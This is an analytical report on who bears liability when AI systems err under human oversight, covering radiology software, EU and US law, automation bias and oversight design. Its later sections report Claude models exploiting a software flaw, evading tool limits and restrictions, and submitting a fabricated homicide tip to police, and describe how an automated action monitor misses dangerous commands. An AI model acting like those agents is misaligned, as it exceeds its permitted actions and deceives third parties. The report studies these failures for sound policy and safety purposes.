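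| Deployer | Staffing, workflow, choice of software | Large policies or own funds | Local results, if it audits them | Usually reliable |
| Developer | Design, testing, warnings | Varies widely | Test results and customers' reports | Reliable only if solvent |
| Shares follow control | Each party's own part | All three need cover | A court reconstructs them later | Depends on joint liability |

On nearly every test, the overseeing clinician is the weakest candidate to bear responsibility. Clinicians carry insurance, but each sees too few of the system's errors to learn its error rate, and they can mostly improve only their own reading.

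The developer knows the most about the system before its release and can correct an error for every hospital at once. But a young company may owe more than it has. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a mathematical model by a compliance consultant, builds on the established economic result that a firm's effective liability cannot exceed the money a claimant can reach. A start-up with $5 million loses the same amount from a $50 million judgment as from a $5 million one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger harm. Insurance could cover the difference, but Bauer notes that policy exclusions for generative AI appeared in January 2026.

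Making developers pay for every error could also discourage useful software. If an AI system prevents ten injuries and causes two, its developer pays for the two and benefits from the ten only through a higher price. But if a hospital is equally liable for bleeds its radiologists miss without AI, the ten prevented injuries reduce its bill and the two new ones increase it, so it has good reason to choose software that does more good than harm. Mello and Guha warn that excessive concern about liability can make health care organisations too conservative about AI, and a rule that applied only to errors made with AI would make this worse.

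On these tests, the most sensible arrangement lets the patient collect full damages from the hospital, which is easy to identify, can usually pay, and deals directly with both the clinician and the developer. The hospital can then recover from the developer any damages that resulted from a bad design or an undisclosed weakness. The clinician would pay only for skipping a check that was worthwhile and feasible.

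The arrangement would work less well for a small clinic. A family practice with two physicians cannot audit a model's errors, has little power to negotiate, and may have no better insurance than the physicians themselves. The case for holding the developer directly liable is much stronger there. A legal shield for clinicians, like the one the American Medical Association has requested, would fit either approach, but only if the hospital or the developer took over the liability. Otherwise it would protect physicians at the expense of injured patients.

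### The European Union's new rules

EU law is about to make claims against developers easier. Member states must put the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) into national law by 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud programs. It covers products that reach the market after the 2026 deadline, so older versions of a scan reader stay under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies them.

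A patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but gets more help than in most American courts. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. These rules address the problem of proof that Mello and Guha found in the United States.

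Under the directive, a developer is also liable to the patient in full when a defect and a third party's conduct both caused the injury, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the third party. A radiologist who carelessly missed the software's error would count as a third party. Under a similar rule, and assuming a defect, the victims in *Benavides* could have claimed the whole $129 million from Tesla instead of a third of it.

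The main uncertainty is what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect software to find every bleed. If a developer states that its system misses 4% of bleeds and it does miss 4%, one of those misses probably does not prove a defect. The patient has a stronger case if the system misses 15% on one type of scanner and the instructions don't mention it. Each country's own law still governs claims that the hospital or clinician was careless, and the directive does not apply in England.

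A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. It included a presumption that, under certain conditions, a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's output. According to Bauer, the European Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) introduces a discussion of renewed calls for such a law, in which a member of the European Parliament describes the gaps the withdrawal left.

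For clinical decision support, that gap is smaller than it sounds. The Commission wrote in the proposal's preamble that the directive didn't need to cover cases in which the AI only gave information or advice and a person then made the decision, because a court can trace such harm to the human's act in the usual way. Most cases in which a clinician followed or overrode a recommendation would therefore have fallen outside the directive. This reasoning also shows how easily a human decision can hide the system's contribution. A court can easily trace harm to a radiologist who trusted a scan the AI hadn't marked, but that doesn't settle whether the radiologist was the person who should have prevented the harm.

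### Proposals in the United States

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025, a US bill, would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they published information about how they trained and specified their models (VentureBeat, 2025). The bill was aimed at tools used by professionals such as doctors, who would have remained responsible for their advice. This is close to making the overseer pay for mistakes, although a clinician who knows a model's limits is better able to avoid them.

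The AI LEAD Act, another bill from 2025, would do nearly the opposite. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Under the text on congress.wiki, a claimant alleging a defective design would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. The label for blurred scans would be a strong example of such an alternative. Patients who could not identify one would have much the same difficulty as they do now.

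By the autumn of 2026, most attention had moved to AI agents that act without anyone's approval. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House preferred lawsuits to new safety rules, while experts doubted that existing law covers agents that go rogue. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill that would make both operators and developers of agents liable for hacking. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) covers a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

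The SAFE AI Act is broader and would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Three members of the House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November 2026, and a discussion draft followed. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to adopt stricter rules (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

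A liability rule for unintended actions suits an agent that breaks into another company's network, since the victim never chose to deal with the model and may have no overseer to sue. The rule is harder to apply to advice. When software misses a bleed and a radiologist then reports the scan as clear, the model has arguably taken no action against the patient. The strict liability bill drafted by the Future of Life Institute would avoid that argument, because claimants would not have to prove that human control was absent, but it covers only catastrophic harm from frontier models. Unless Congress writes a rule that covers both advice and actions, a patient with a missed bleed would still depend mainly on state negligence and product liability law.

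## What an overseer must be able to do before blame is fair

A hospital can make a radiologist answerable for every scan its software reads without giving the radiologist the time, information or authority to catch the software's mistakes. Negligence law takes some account of working conditions, since it asks what a careful practitioner would have done in the same circumstances. Whether blame would be fair is a separate question, and it depends on what the overseer was actually able to do. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer can do this reliably only if they:

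- have the power to change what the system does or what happens as a result;
- know enough about the system and the case to see the risk and what would reduce it;
- have enough control over themselves to choose an action and carry it out;
- intend to do the job properly.

On this account, power, knowledge and self-control together make an overseer morally responsible for the result. Responsibility does not require good intentions, though good oversight does, so an overseer who could have prevented the harm but didn't care to has no excuse. Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the task. Sterz and colleagues warn against using their account as a legal definition, because legal responsibility varies between countries and areas of law.

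An overseer who has an excuse at the moment of decision may still have done something wrong earlier. A surgeon who operates after two nights without sleep may be unable to prevent a lapse of attention, but could have declined to start. Similarly, overseers who know they can't do their job properly should report it and sometimes refuse to continue.

### When to excuse the overseer

**No authority.** Suppose dosing software recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and a physician signs the order. The nurse who has to give the drug notices the mistake but has no authority to cancel the order. Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that only seem to exist, such as a stop button that doesn't work, from those that are real but unattractive, such as a button that halts a whole production line. The nurse can still phone the physician at three in the morning or decline to give the drug, and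 both options are unattractive but real. The nurse therefore has an excuse for the order but not for keeping quiet and giving the drug. If the nurse objects, the physician insists and a colleague gives the drug, the nurse has done what they could.

A radiologist who has four seconds for a head CT, which consists of dozens of images, can do little more than glance at the software's mark. Sterz and colleagues expect time pressure to reduce what the overseer knows and, in extreme cases, to remove the power to intervene. Hours of such work also cause exhaustion, which weakens self-control. It would be unfair to blame the radiologist for missing a faint bleed under these conditions.

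But the radiologist knows about the pace within the first hour, and signing a report that implies a proper reading is a choice. The radiologist should report the problem and, if nothing changes, stop signing. If that would leave patients with no reader overnight, it is better to read the most worrying scans properly and label the rest as read by software alone, so that the emergency physicians know what they are relying on. Trainees who could lose their jobs have less freedom, and a written complaint may be all we can fairly expect of them. Once the hospital has received the complaint, it bears most of the fault for later misses.

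Attention can also fail when there is no hurry. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Trying harder won't prevent this, but the employer can redesign the job.

A radiologist who has never seen the software's error rate can't tell whether a careful reading justifies overriding it. In the earlier worked example, half the software's flags were false, and a careful radiologist who saw no bleed could reasonably dismiss one. Now suppose that only one flag in ten is false and the radiologist is again right about 90% of bleeds and 90% of clear scans. Of 1,000 flagged scans, 900 show a bleed, and the radiologist misses 90 of those. The radiologist also correctly reads 90 of the 100 clear scans as clear. Of the 180 scans the radiologist reads as clear, half therefore show a bleed. That is far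 above the one-in-six threshold for an override, so the same careful reading no longer justifies dismissing the flag.

Not knowing how reliable the system is excuses a radiologist's misjudged override but not a careless reading, because the radiologist should look carefully however reliable the system is. It also stops being a good excuse once the radiologist has had time to ask the hospital. A locum on a first night shift has a much better excuse than a head of department who has used the software for two years. If the hospital has no reliability figure, the radiologist should ask for second readings more often, and the hospital is at fault for relying on a system it hasn't measured.

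Suppose the hospital pays a radiologist $30 a scan and each scan takes five minutes. The second look that reasonable care required in the earlier Hand formula example also takes five minutes, so it costs the radiologist a $30 fee but saves the patient an expected $2,500. A radiologist who skips it has the power, knowledge and self-control to do better and is fully responsible. The hospital can be responsible too, since it chose to reward speed and could have paid for second looks. The radiologist may accept this kind of pay, but should still take the second look and tell the hospital that its pay scheme encourages skipping it. If the hospital also sets a quota that makes second looks impossible, the radiologist has the same excuse as one given four seconds a scan, and the same duty to report the problem.

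### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns several of these conditions into duties for the developer, which it calls the provider, and for the deployer. The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as amended up to July 2026, lists what the developer must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

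- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The developer can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

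The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a deployer, such as a hospital. The hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use. This duty falls on the hospital rather than the individual radiologist.

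If the dosing software counted as high-risk, a hospital would breach Article 26 by making the nurse responsible for overseeing it without giving them authority to stop an order. A developer that kept its error rates from radiologists would have trouble showing that it had enabled them to understand the system's limitations. Allowing four seconds a scan is arguably a failure to provide the necessary support, although neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions time or pay. Sterz and colleagues note that the Act says little about overseers' intentions, and that Article 14 covers interpreting the system's output but not understanding its input. A radiologist who doesn't know that the software uses only today's images, for example, can't tell how much weight to give last year's scan against the software's answer.

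Whether an overseer was negligent remains a matter for national law, but a breach of Article 26 of the Act could help a patient argue that the hospital was careless. Hospitals must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise, but patients usually have years to sue, so the logs may be gone by the time they do.

### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates.

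| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law (Annex I), such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

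The National Law Review names medical devices among the products in the later group, so the deadline for most software that reads scans is August 2028. The exemption for existing systems could matter more to patients than the delay. Once a developer has lawfully sold one unit of a model, it can keep selling that model after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A hospital that installs a bleed detector in 2027 might never come under Articles 14 and 26, though a major software update would end the exemption.

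The amendment also lets the European Commission limit the developer's duties, including those in Article 14, where existing product law protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It cannot use this power to limit the hospital's duties under Article 26.

Developers and deployers already have a related duty to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but since July the law has stated explicitly that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

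### Who should counter automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act expressly makes only the developer responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias. The developer controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment, which also affect the bias. A warning in the developer's manual would not help a radiologist whose hospital schedules 900 scans an hour.

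One proposed solution is to read Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act together. If overseers need training and support, and the Act treats automation bias as important enough to name, then hospitals should have to counter the causes of that bias that they control. This reading is sensible, but a hospital could reply that Article 26 never mentions automation bias. Amending Article 26 would be safer than waiting for a court to accept this reading.

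Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that awareness is the right goal. Reducing an overseer's workload can reduce automation bias without raising awareness of it, and a developer may think a notice is enough to make overseers aware. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, the measures must make the bias less likely. They want the Act's forthcoming technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies.

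Proving a violation would be difficult because a single wrong decision rarely shows that the overseer was biased, and testing the workflow in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions and the timestamps on decisions.

A developer that worries only about automation bias could also overcorrect by designing its system to make overseers distrust it. Radiologists would then override more correct findings, which would harm patients and hospitals. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may allow this risk to protect human autonomy. That trade-off is bad for a patient with a bleed, who is as badly off when the radiologist rejects a correct output as when the radiologist trusts a wrong one.

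### Rules for designing oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a job for several people. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report. Systemic oversight looks for problems across many cases, such as declining accuracy. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In the paper's example of software that detects brain bleeds, a senior radiologist audits decisions and safety officers watch for changes in the AI's performance. A radiologist who reads one scan at a time can't see a gradual decline in accuracy, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing it.

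Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. That is a good test for the six rules below, although there is little evidence for some of them.

**An overseer must be able to record an opinion before seeing the AI's.** People who see a system's answer tend to notice the evidence that fits it. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide seems to reduce this effect, though it also makes them less willing to accept the system. In the dermatology study described earlier, physicians answered first and rarely gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's, but the study doesn't show how many they would have got wrong if they had seen the AI's answer first. The experiment with one or two readings suggests that answering first also reduces the blame jurors assign. Since people tend to stick to their first opinion, a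 second reader should review high-stakes cases where the overseer disagrees with the AI.

**The overseer should see the error rate at the moment of decision.** The most useful figure is how often the software was right at this hospital when it flagged a scan and the radiologist saw nothing. The calculation above shows why this figure matters, but little direct evidence shows that displaying it improves decisions. According to Sterz and colleagues, studies that displayed the system's confidence in each answer had inconsistent results.

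In another method, called conformal prediction, the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. This made decisions more accurate in some tasks. But the person can't choose an answer outside the set, so it would be unfair to blame them if the set didn't contain the right answer.

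A hospital should work out how long a proper check takes and schedule enough time for it. If a check takes five minutes, a radiologist can do 96 in an eight-hour shift. A hospital with 480 scans a day therefore needs five radiologists, or it has to choose which scans its radiologists will check. Sterz and colleagues suggest tools that select the outputs most in need of review. If one radiologist checks 96 scans and the software handles the other 384 alone, the hospital should say so and accept responsibility for those 384. This would be more honest than having the radiologist approve all 480 at a minute each. A hospital doesn't need a trial to show that four seconds is too short, but it would have to measure whether three minutes is enough.

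**Overseers should be asked for reasons when they agree as well as when they override.** If only overrides require a report, agreeing is less work. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers may then leave an output alone because they have no good explanation for rejecting it. Asking for reasons in both cases removes this incentive, but overseers agree with most outputs and would soon write stock phrases if they had to explain every agreement. A hospital could ask for reasons for a random one in 20 agreements, which is about five a day for a radiologist who reads 96 scans a day. The argument for this rule rests on incentives, and requiring reasons for overrides had mixed results in the studies of drug alerts.

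A hospital could test whether radiologists catch an AI's errors by adding old scans with known results and wrong AI outputs to their lists. Airport security systems do something similar when they insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of bags to see whether screeners notice them. The software would have to reveal the test as soon as the radiologist decided, before a report reached anyone. The tests should include both missed bleeds and false flags, or radiologists would learn to distrust the AI only when it clears a scan or only when it flags one. The closest evidence Sterz and colleagues cite is that people who had experienced a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later.

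Test cases are better for judging a department than a person. If a radiologist catches 16 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be from 58% to 92%. If 20 radiologists together catch 320 of 400, the department's rate is probably between 76% and 84%. A hospital shouldn't discipline anyone over the first result, but it could use the second to decide whether its workflow is safe.

An audit should cover the AI recommendations that radiologists follow as well as those they override. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases. Radiologists correct 12 of the errors and follow the other eight, but they also override six correct outputs. An audit of only the 18 overrides would find the six mistakes and miss the eight errors that radiologists accepted. The hospital might conclude that it should discourage overrides, even though they reduced the total number of errors from 20 to 14.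 If radiologists working without the AI would have made more than 14 errors, the combination is better than either alone, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy.

The accepted errors are harder to find because there are only eight among 982 agreements, so a random sample of 100 would contain fewer than one on average. The hospital would do better to look for patients whose later scans or return visits suggest a missed bleed, then have a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome read the original scan mixed in with others.

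### Attention or paperwork

A hospital could follow all of these rules on paper and still have inattentive overseers. Bauer argues that regulators can check whether a hospital has assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether that person is able to override the system. He adds that this ability declines when the system is good, because overseers get little practice. He cites a study in which 40 clinicians used AI to diagnose knee ligament tears on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with its help.

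Paperwork also takes attention away from patients. A radiologist who spends 20 seconds writing a reason for each of 96 scans uses 32 minutes, enough to check six more scans. Worse, a hospital could use the paperwork to shift blame. A certificate from a course on automation bias makes it easier to say that a radiologist should have known better, even if the hospital gave them no time to apply what they had learned. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

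The objection is strongest against rules that only produce records, such as certificates and written reasons. It is weaker against planted cases, because a radiologist can't catch a planted error by filling in a form. Planted cases can also show whether the other rules work. If radiologists don't catch more planted errors after the hospital starts asking for written reasons, it should stop asking and let them spend the time reading scans. The hospital has to keep the planted cases realistic, since radiologists who learn to recognise them will do well on the tests without becoming more careful with patients.

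Hospitals may be reluctant to measure how often overseers catch errors, because a poor result could become evidence against them. Many US states reduce this risk by restricting the use of hospitals' internal quality reviews in malpractice suits. But the same protection can keep useful evidence from an overseer. For example, a radiologist accused of missing a bleed while working at the pace the hospital set might be unable to show the jury that the hospital knew its radiologists caught only 40% of planted errors at that pace.

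## Oversight when the AI is more capable than the overseer

A radiologist who dismisses an AI flag today can often defend the decision because the software raises many false alarms or did not have last year's scan. As the software improves, many of these defences will fail. Sterz and colleagues find it ironic that people build such systems to avoid the mistakes of human experts, then put the same experts in charge of overseeing them. As the systems outperform the experts by a wider margin, more of the experts' overrides will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

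### Who is right in a disagreement

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, such as bleed or no bleed, and the overseer's errors are independent of the system's. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the overseer is right with probability *h* and the system with probability *a*, the overseer alone is right in *h*(1 − *a*) of all cases, and the system alone in *a*(1 − *h*). The share of disagreements in which the overseer is right is therefore

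*h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)].

The table applies this to an overseer who is right 90% of the time. The last column, calculated from the override threshold, shows how many times worse following a wrong answer must be than overriding a right one before the overseer should override the AI.

| System accuracy | Disagreements per 10,000 cases | Overseer right | Share | Harm ratio needed |
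|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,600 | 1,800 | 69% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 1,800 | 900 | 50% | 1 |
| 99% | 1,080 | 90 | 8% | 11 |
| 99.9% | 1,008 | 9 | 0.9% | 111 |

In every row, the overseer notices nine in ten of the system's errors. But when the system is 99.9% accurate, the overseer also objects to 999 correct answers for every nine errors caught, so 99% of the objections are false alarms, much like the drug alerts that physicians learn to ignore.

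Such an alarm can still be useful, even if it is usually wrong, when a better test is available and the alarm leads to that test rather than straight to an override. Testing the 1,008 cases where the overseer disagrees with the AI would find nine of the ten errors, whereas finding nine by testing cases at random would take about 9,000 tests.

### Where the formula misleads

If the overseer and the system tend to make mistakes on the same cases, assuming that their errors are independent overstates how often the overseer is right when they disagree. With the system 99% accurate and the overseer 90%, independent errors would make the overseer right in about 8% of disagreements. If both struggle with the same faint bleeds, so that the overseer catches only 50 of the system's 100 errors in 10,000 cases, that share falls to 5%. Even if the two never made a mistake on the same case, it would be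 only 9%.

A bigger problem is that average accuracy hides the cases where the overseer has evidence the system lacks, such as last year's scan. Suppose the old scan matters for one patient in 100, and for those patients the software is right half the time and the radiologist 98% of the time. When they disagree about such a patient, the radiologist is right in 98% of cases, though the software may still be 99% accurate overall. A radiologist who overrides the software only for these patients improves on its results, but overriding it at every disagreement makes them far worse. Such cases will become rarer as developers give their systems old scans and full patient records.

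The formula also counts all errors equally, although a system's one error in 1,000 cases may be trivial or fatal. And when a question has many possible answers, as a treatment plan does, the system and the overseer may both be wrong, so showing that the system made a mistake doesn't show that the overseer's alternative was better.

### When a check stops being worth its cost

The earlier calculation assumed an error rate of 2%, which made a check worth $5,000. If the error rate falls to 0.01%, the same check is worth 0.0001 × 0.5 × $500,000, or $25. A second look at a scan costs $30, so it is no longer required under the Hand formula and may no longer be required under ordinary negligence law.

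In a million scans, this system would still make 100 errors and cause $50 million of harm. A second look at every scan would cost $30 million and prevent $25 million of that harm. Skipping the second looks would save $5 million overall, but a patient injured by one of the 100 errors may find that no one was negligent.

The $25 estimate is also uncertain. A radiologist who checks 96 scans a day would encounter one error about every 104 working days, and few people keep looking carefully for something they hardly ever find. If the radiologist caught a twentieth of the errors instead of half, the check would be worth $2.50. The hospital would also need evidence that the error rate is this low. If it confirmed 30,000 results and found no errors, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.01%, but it would have to repeat the test after a major update.

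An update could also push the error rate back up to 2% overnight in every hospital that uses the software. A hospital with 480 scans a day could watch for this by giving a random one in 20 a second look, at an average cost of $1.50 a scan. If the error rate jumped to 2%, these checks would catch an error about every four days. At 0.01%, they would catch one about every two years, so finding one in the first week would be a strong warning. Checking a sample can therefore still be justified when checking every scan no longer is.

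### One approval, hundreds of actions

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking many steps itself, such as running commands, editing files and filling in forms. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 500 steps has a 39% chance of causing harm at least once. Someone who approved only the task has seen none of these steps. Many agents therefore ask for permission before risky steps, which makes the user an overseer who has to answer repeated pop-ups.

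The best published data on how often users approve an AI agent's proposals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. But when the agent presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

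Tired programmers approve commands for the same reason tired physicians override drug alerts: it lets them get on with their work. A high approval rate, like a high override rate, doesn't by itself prove carelessness.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A second AI model that automatically reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

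The results also show that the independence assumption can fail badly. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them. At their average catch rate, they would have caught about 16. Adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a bad command could not damage their own projects. A programmer looking after a live database would probably be more careful. But real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so differences in their work may explain some of that gap.

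In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for many users. In an earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

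Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice could matter in court, because a company whose agent deleted its customer records would have to explain why nobody had reviewed the command when the developer had advised it to. Showing that everyone else clicks "approve" would not help the company much. Most people who oversee agents are not physicians, so the ordinary negligence rule applies, and a jury may find a common habit careless. The programmer who missed the dangerous command after 50 safe ones has a better excuse than an employer who knew how often reviewers catch such commands and relied on the approval prompts anyway.

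Some users seem to be moving away from approving every step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupt it more often. According to the wiki jc-aiwiki, which summarises the same Anthropic study, automatic approval rises with experience from 20% to more than 40%, and interruptions rise from 5% to about 9%. Letting the agent run and interrupting it may be better oversight than clicking through prompts, but the figures don't show how many interruptions prevented a mistake.

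### A false tip about a murder

Sometimes no human makes a decision at the moment of harm. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which its Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data, and evaded a web-fetching tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

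The best-documented case began on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

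Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police tip system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

The model made no recommendation here, so there was none to follow or override. People made their decisions earlier, when they wrote the instructions and let the model act on live websites, and later, when they chose how soon to search the logs. A negligence claim would probably fail because the tip seems to have injured no one. But if detectives had believed it and arrested a man who lived on the street named in the tip, his lawyer could argue that Anthropic should have banned form submissions or used copies of the websites,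 either of which would have been a small burden compared with the harm of a wrongful arrest.

That argument looks stronger in hindsight than it is, because the instructions also left out many things that never went wrong. A court would have to ask what a careful tester would have prohibited beforehand. That probably includes submitting forms to strangers, which is one of the most common ways to affect the outside world through a web page. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), Anthropic's view is that clearer targets and boundaries might have avoided some of the failures, but that people give agents vague tasks every day. A precaution that works only when the instructions are complete will therefore fail often.

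### Keeping a human veto

One response is to let a person overrule the system however accurate it is, and to accept the extra errors. In the example of the 99% accurate system, an overseer who vetoes every answer they disagree with corrects 90 errors per 10,000 cases but introduces 990, raising the total from 100 to 1,000. In medicine, those errors injure patients, and the rule is hard to defend to them.

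A mistaken veto does much less harm when it only causes delay. Suppose an agent wants to delete what it takes to be old backups. Refusing costs $200 in lost time, and deleting the wrong files costs $500,000, which is 2,500 times as much. Even if the agent is right 99.9% of the time, the overseer should refuse when in doubt, because a ratio of 111 would be enough to justify refusing. The veto stays worthwhile until the agent's accuracy passes about 99.996%. A radiologist has no such safe option, because rejecting a correct flag leaves a bleed untreated. The overseer of an agent that controls ventilators also lacks one, since stopping the agent may be the most dangerous choice.

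A veto also protects against errors that past accuracy doesn't predict, such as those caused by a faulty update or an unusual patient. Froomkin and colleagues' worry about physicians who always defer applies here too. The veto's main weakness is that overseers may not use it. It offers little protection if they approve 97% of requests and catch only one dangerous command in seven.

### Reviewing only what cannot be undone

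Overseers may do better to review only high-stakes or irreversible actions. Reviewing 500 actions at a minute each takes more than eight hours, while reviewing ten irreversible ones at five minutes each takes 50 minutes. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people exercise judgment when requests are infrequent and substantial, though the rate may also be high because plans give them more to disagree with.

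Deciding in advance which actions matter is difficult. Filling in a web form usually looks harmless, but not if the form belongs to a homicide unit. Harm can also build up from actions that are each trivial. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a full diary, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The research leader considers mentoring students an important duty and would object to the pattern, yet no single refusal would have seemed worth reviewing.

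Selective review also brings the overseer in late. Gaube and colleagues note that a person can safely take over from an AI system only if they are sufficiently aware of the situation. An overseer consulted at an agent's 400th step hasn't followed the first 399 and may have to rely on the agent's own summary of them. The overseer therefore needs an independent record of what the agent did, and time to read it.

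### Judging the process, and deciding who pays

If errors are rare, outcomes are weak evidence of how careful an overseer was. A radiologist who reads 22,000 scans a year with software that has a 0.01% error rate will encounter about two errors a year. A careful reader might catch one and a careless reader neither, but luck could easily reverse that. Judging overseers by how they worked is fairer, and the experiment with one or two readings suggests that jurors are at least willing to consider it.

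But a good process has to find errors. If people catch only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, an overseer who conscientiously opens and approves the next 50 has followed the procedure but will probably miss most of the dangerous ones. Employers can test whether the procedure works by planting errors, as Anthropic did. Judging overseers by their process also means that people injured despite a careful overseer get no compensation unless someone else pays.

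This strengthens the case for moving liability to the deployer and the developer as they gain control. Anthropic's automated check illustrates how much a developer can control. In the earlier evaluation, its fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage reduced the wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic may well have been right to accept more misses for the sake of convenience, since users who find a check annoying can switch it off, but a person who relies on the check didn't make that choice.

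One reason not to treat a click on "approve" as accepting liability is that doing so would give the developer an incentive to ask for approval as often as possible, since each approval would move the legal risk from the developer to the user. Vendors of drug alerts had a similar incentive to warn too often.

The case against moving all liability to the developer is that users control things the developer can't see. A user decides which passwords an agent can access and whether the company keeps backups, so the earlier argument for dividing liability according to control also applies to agents.

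### Supervising the whole system

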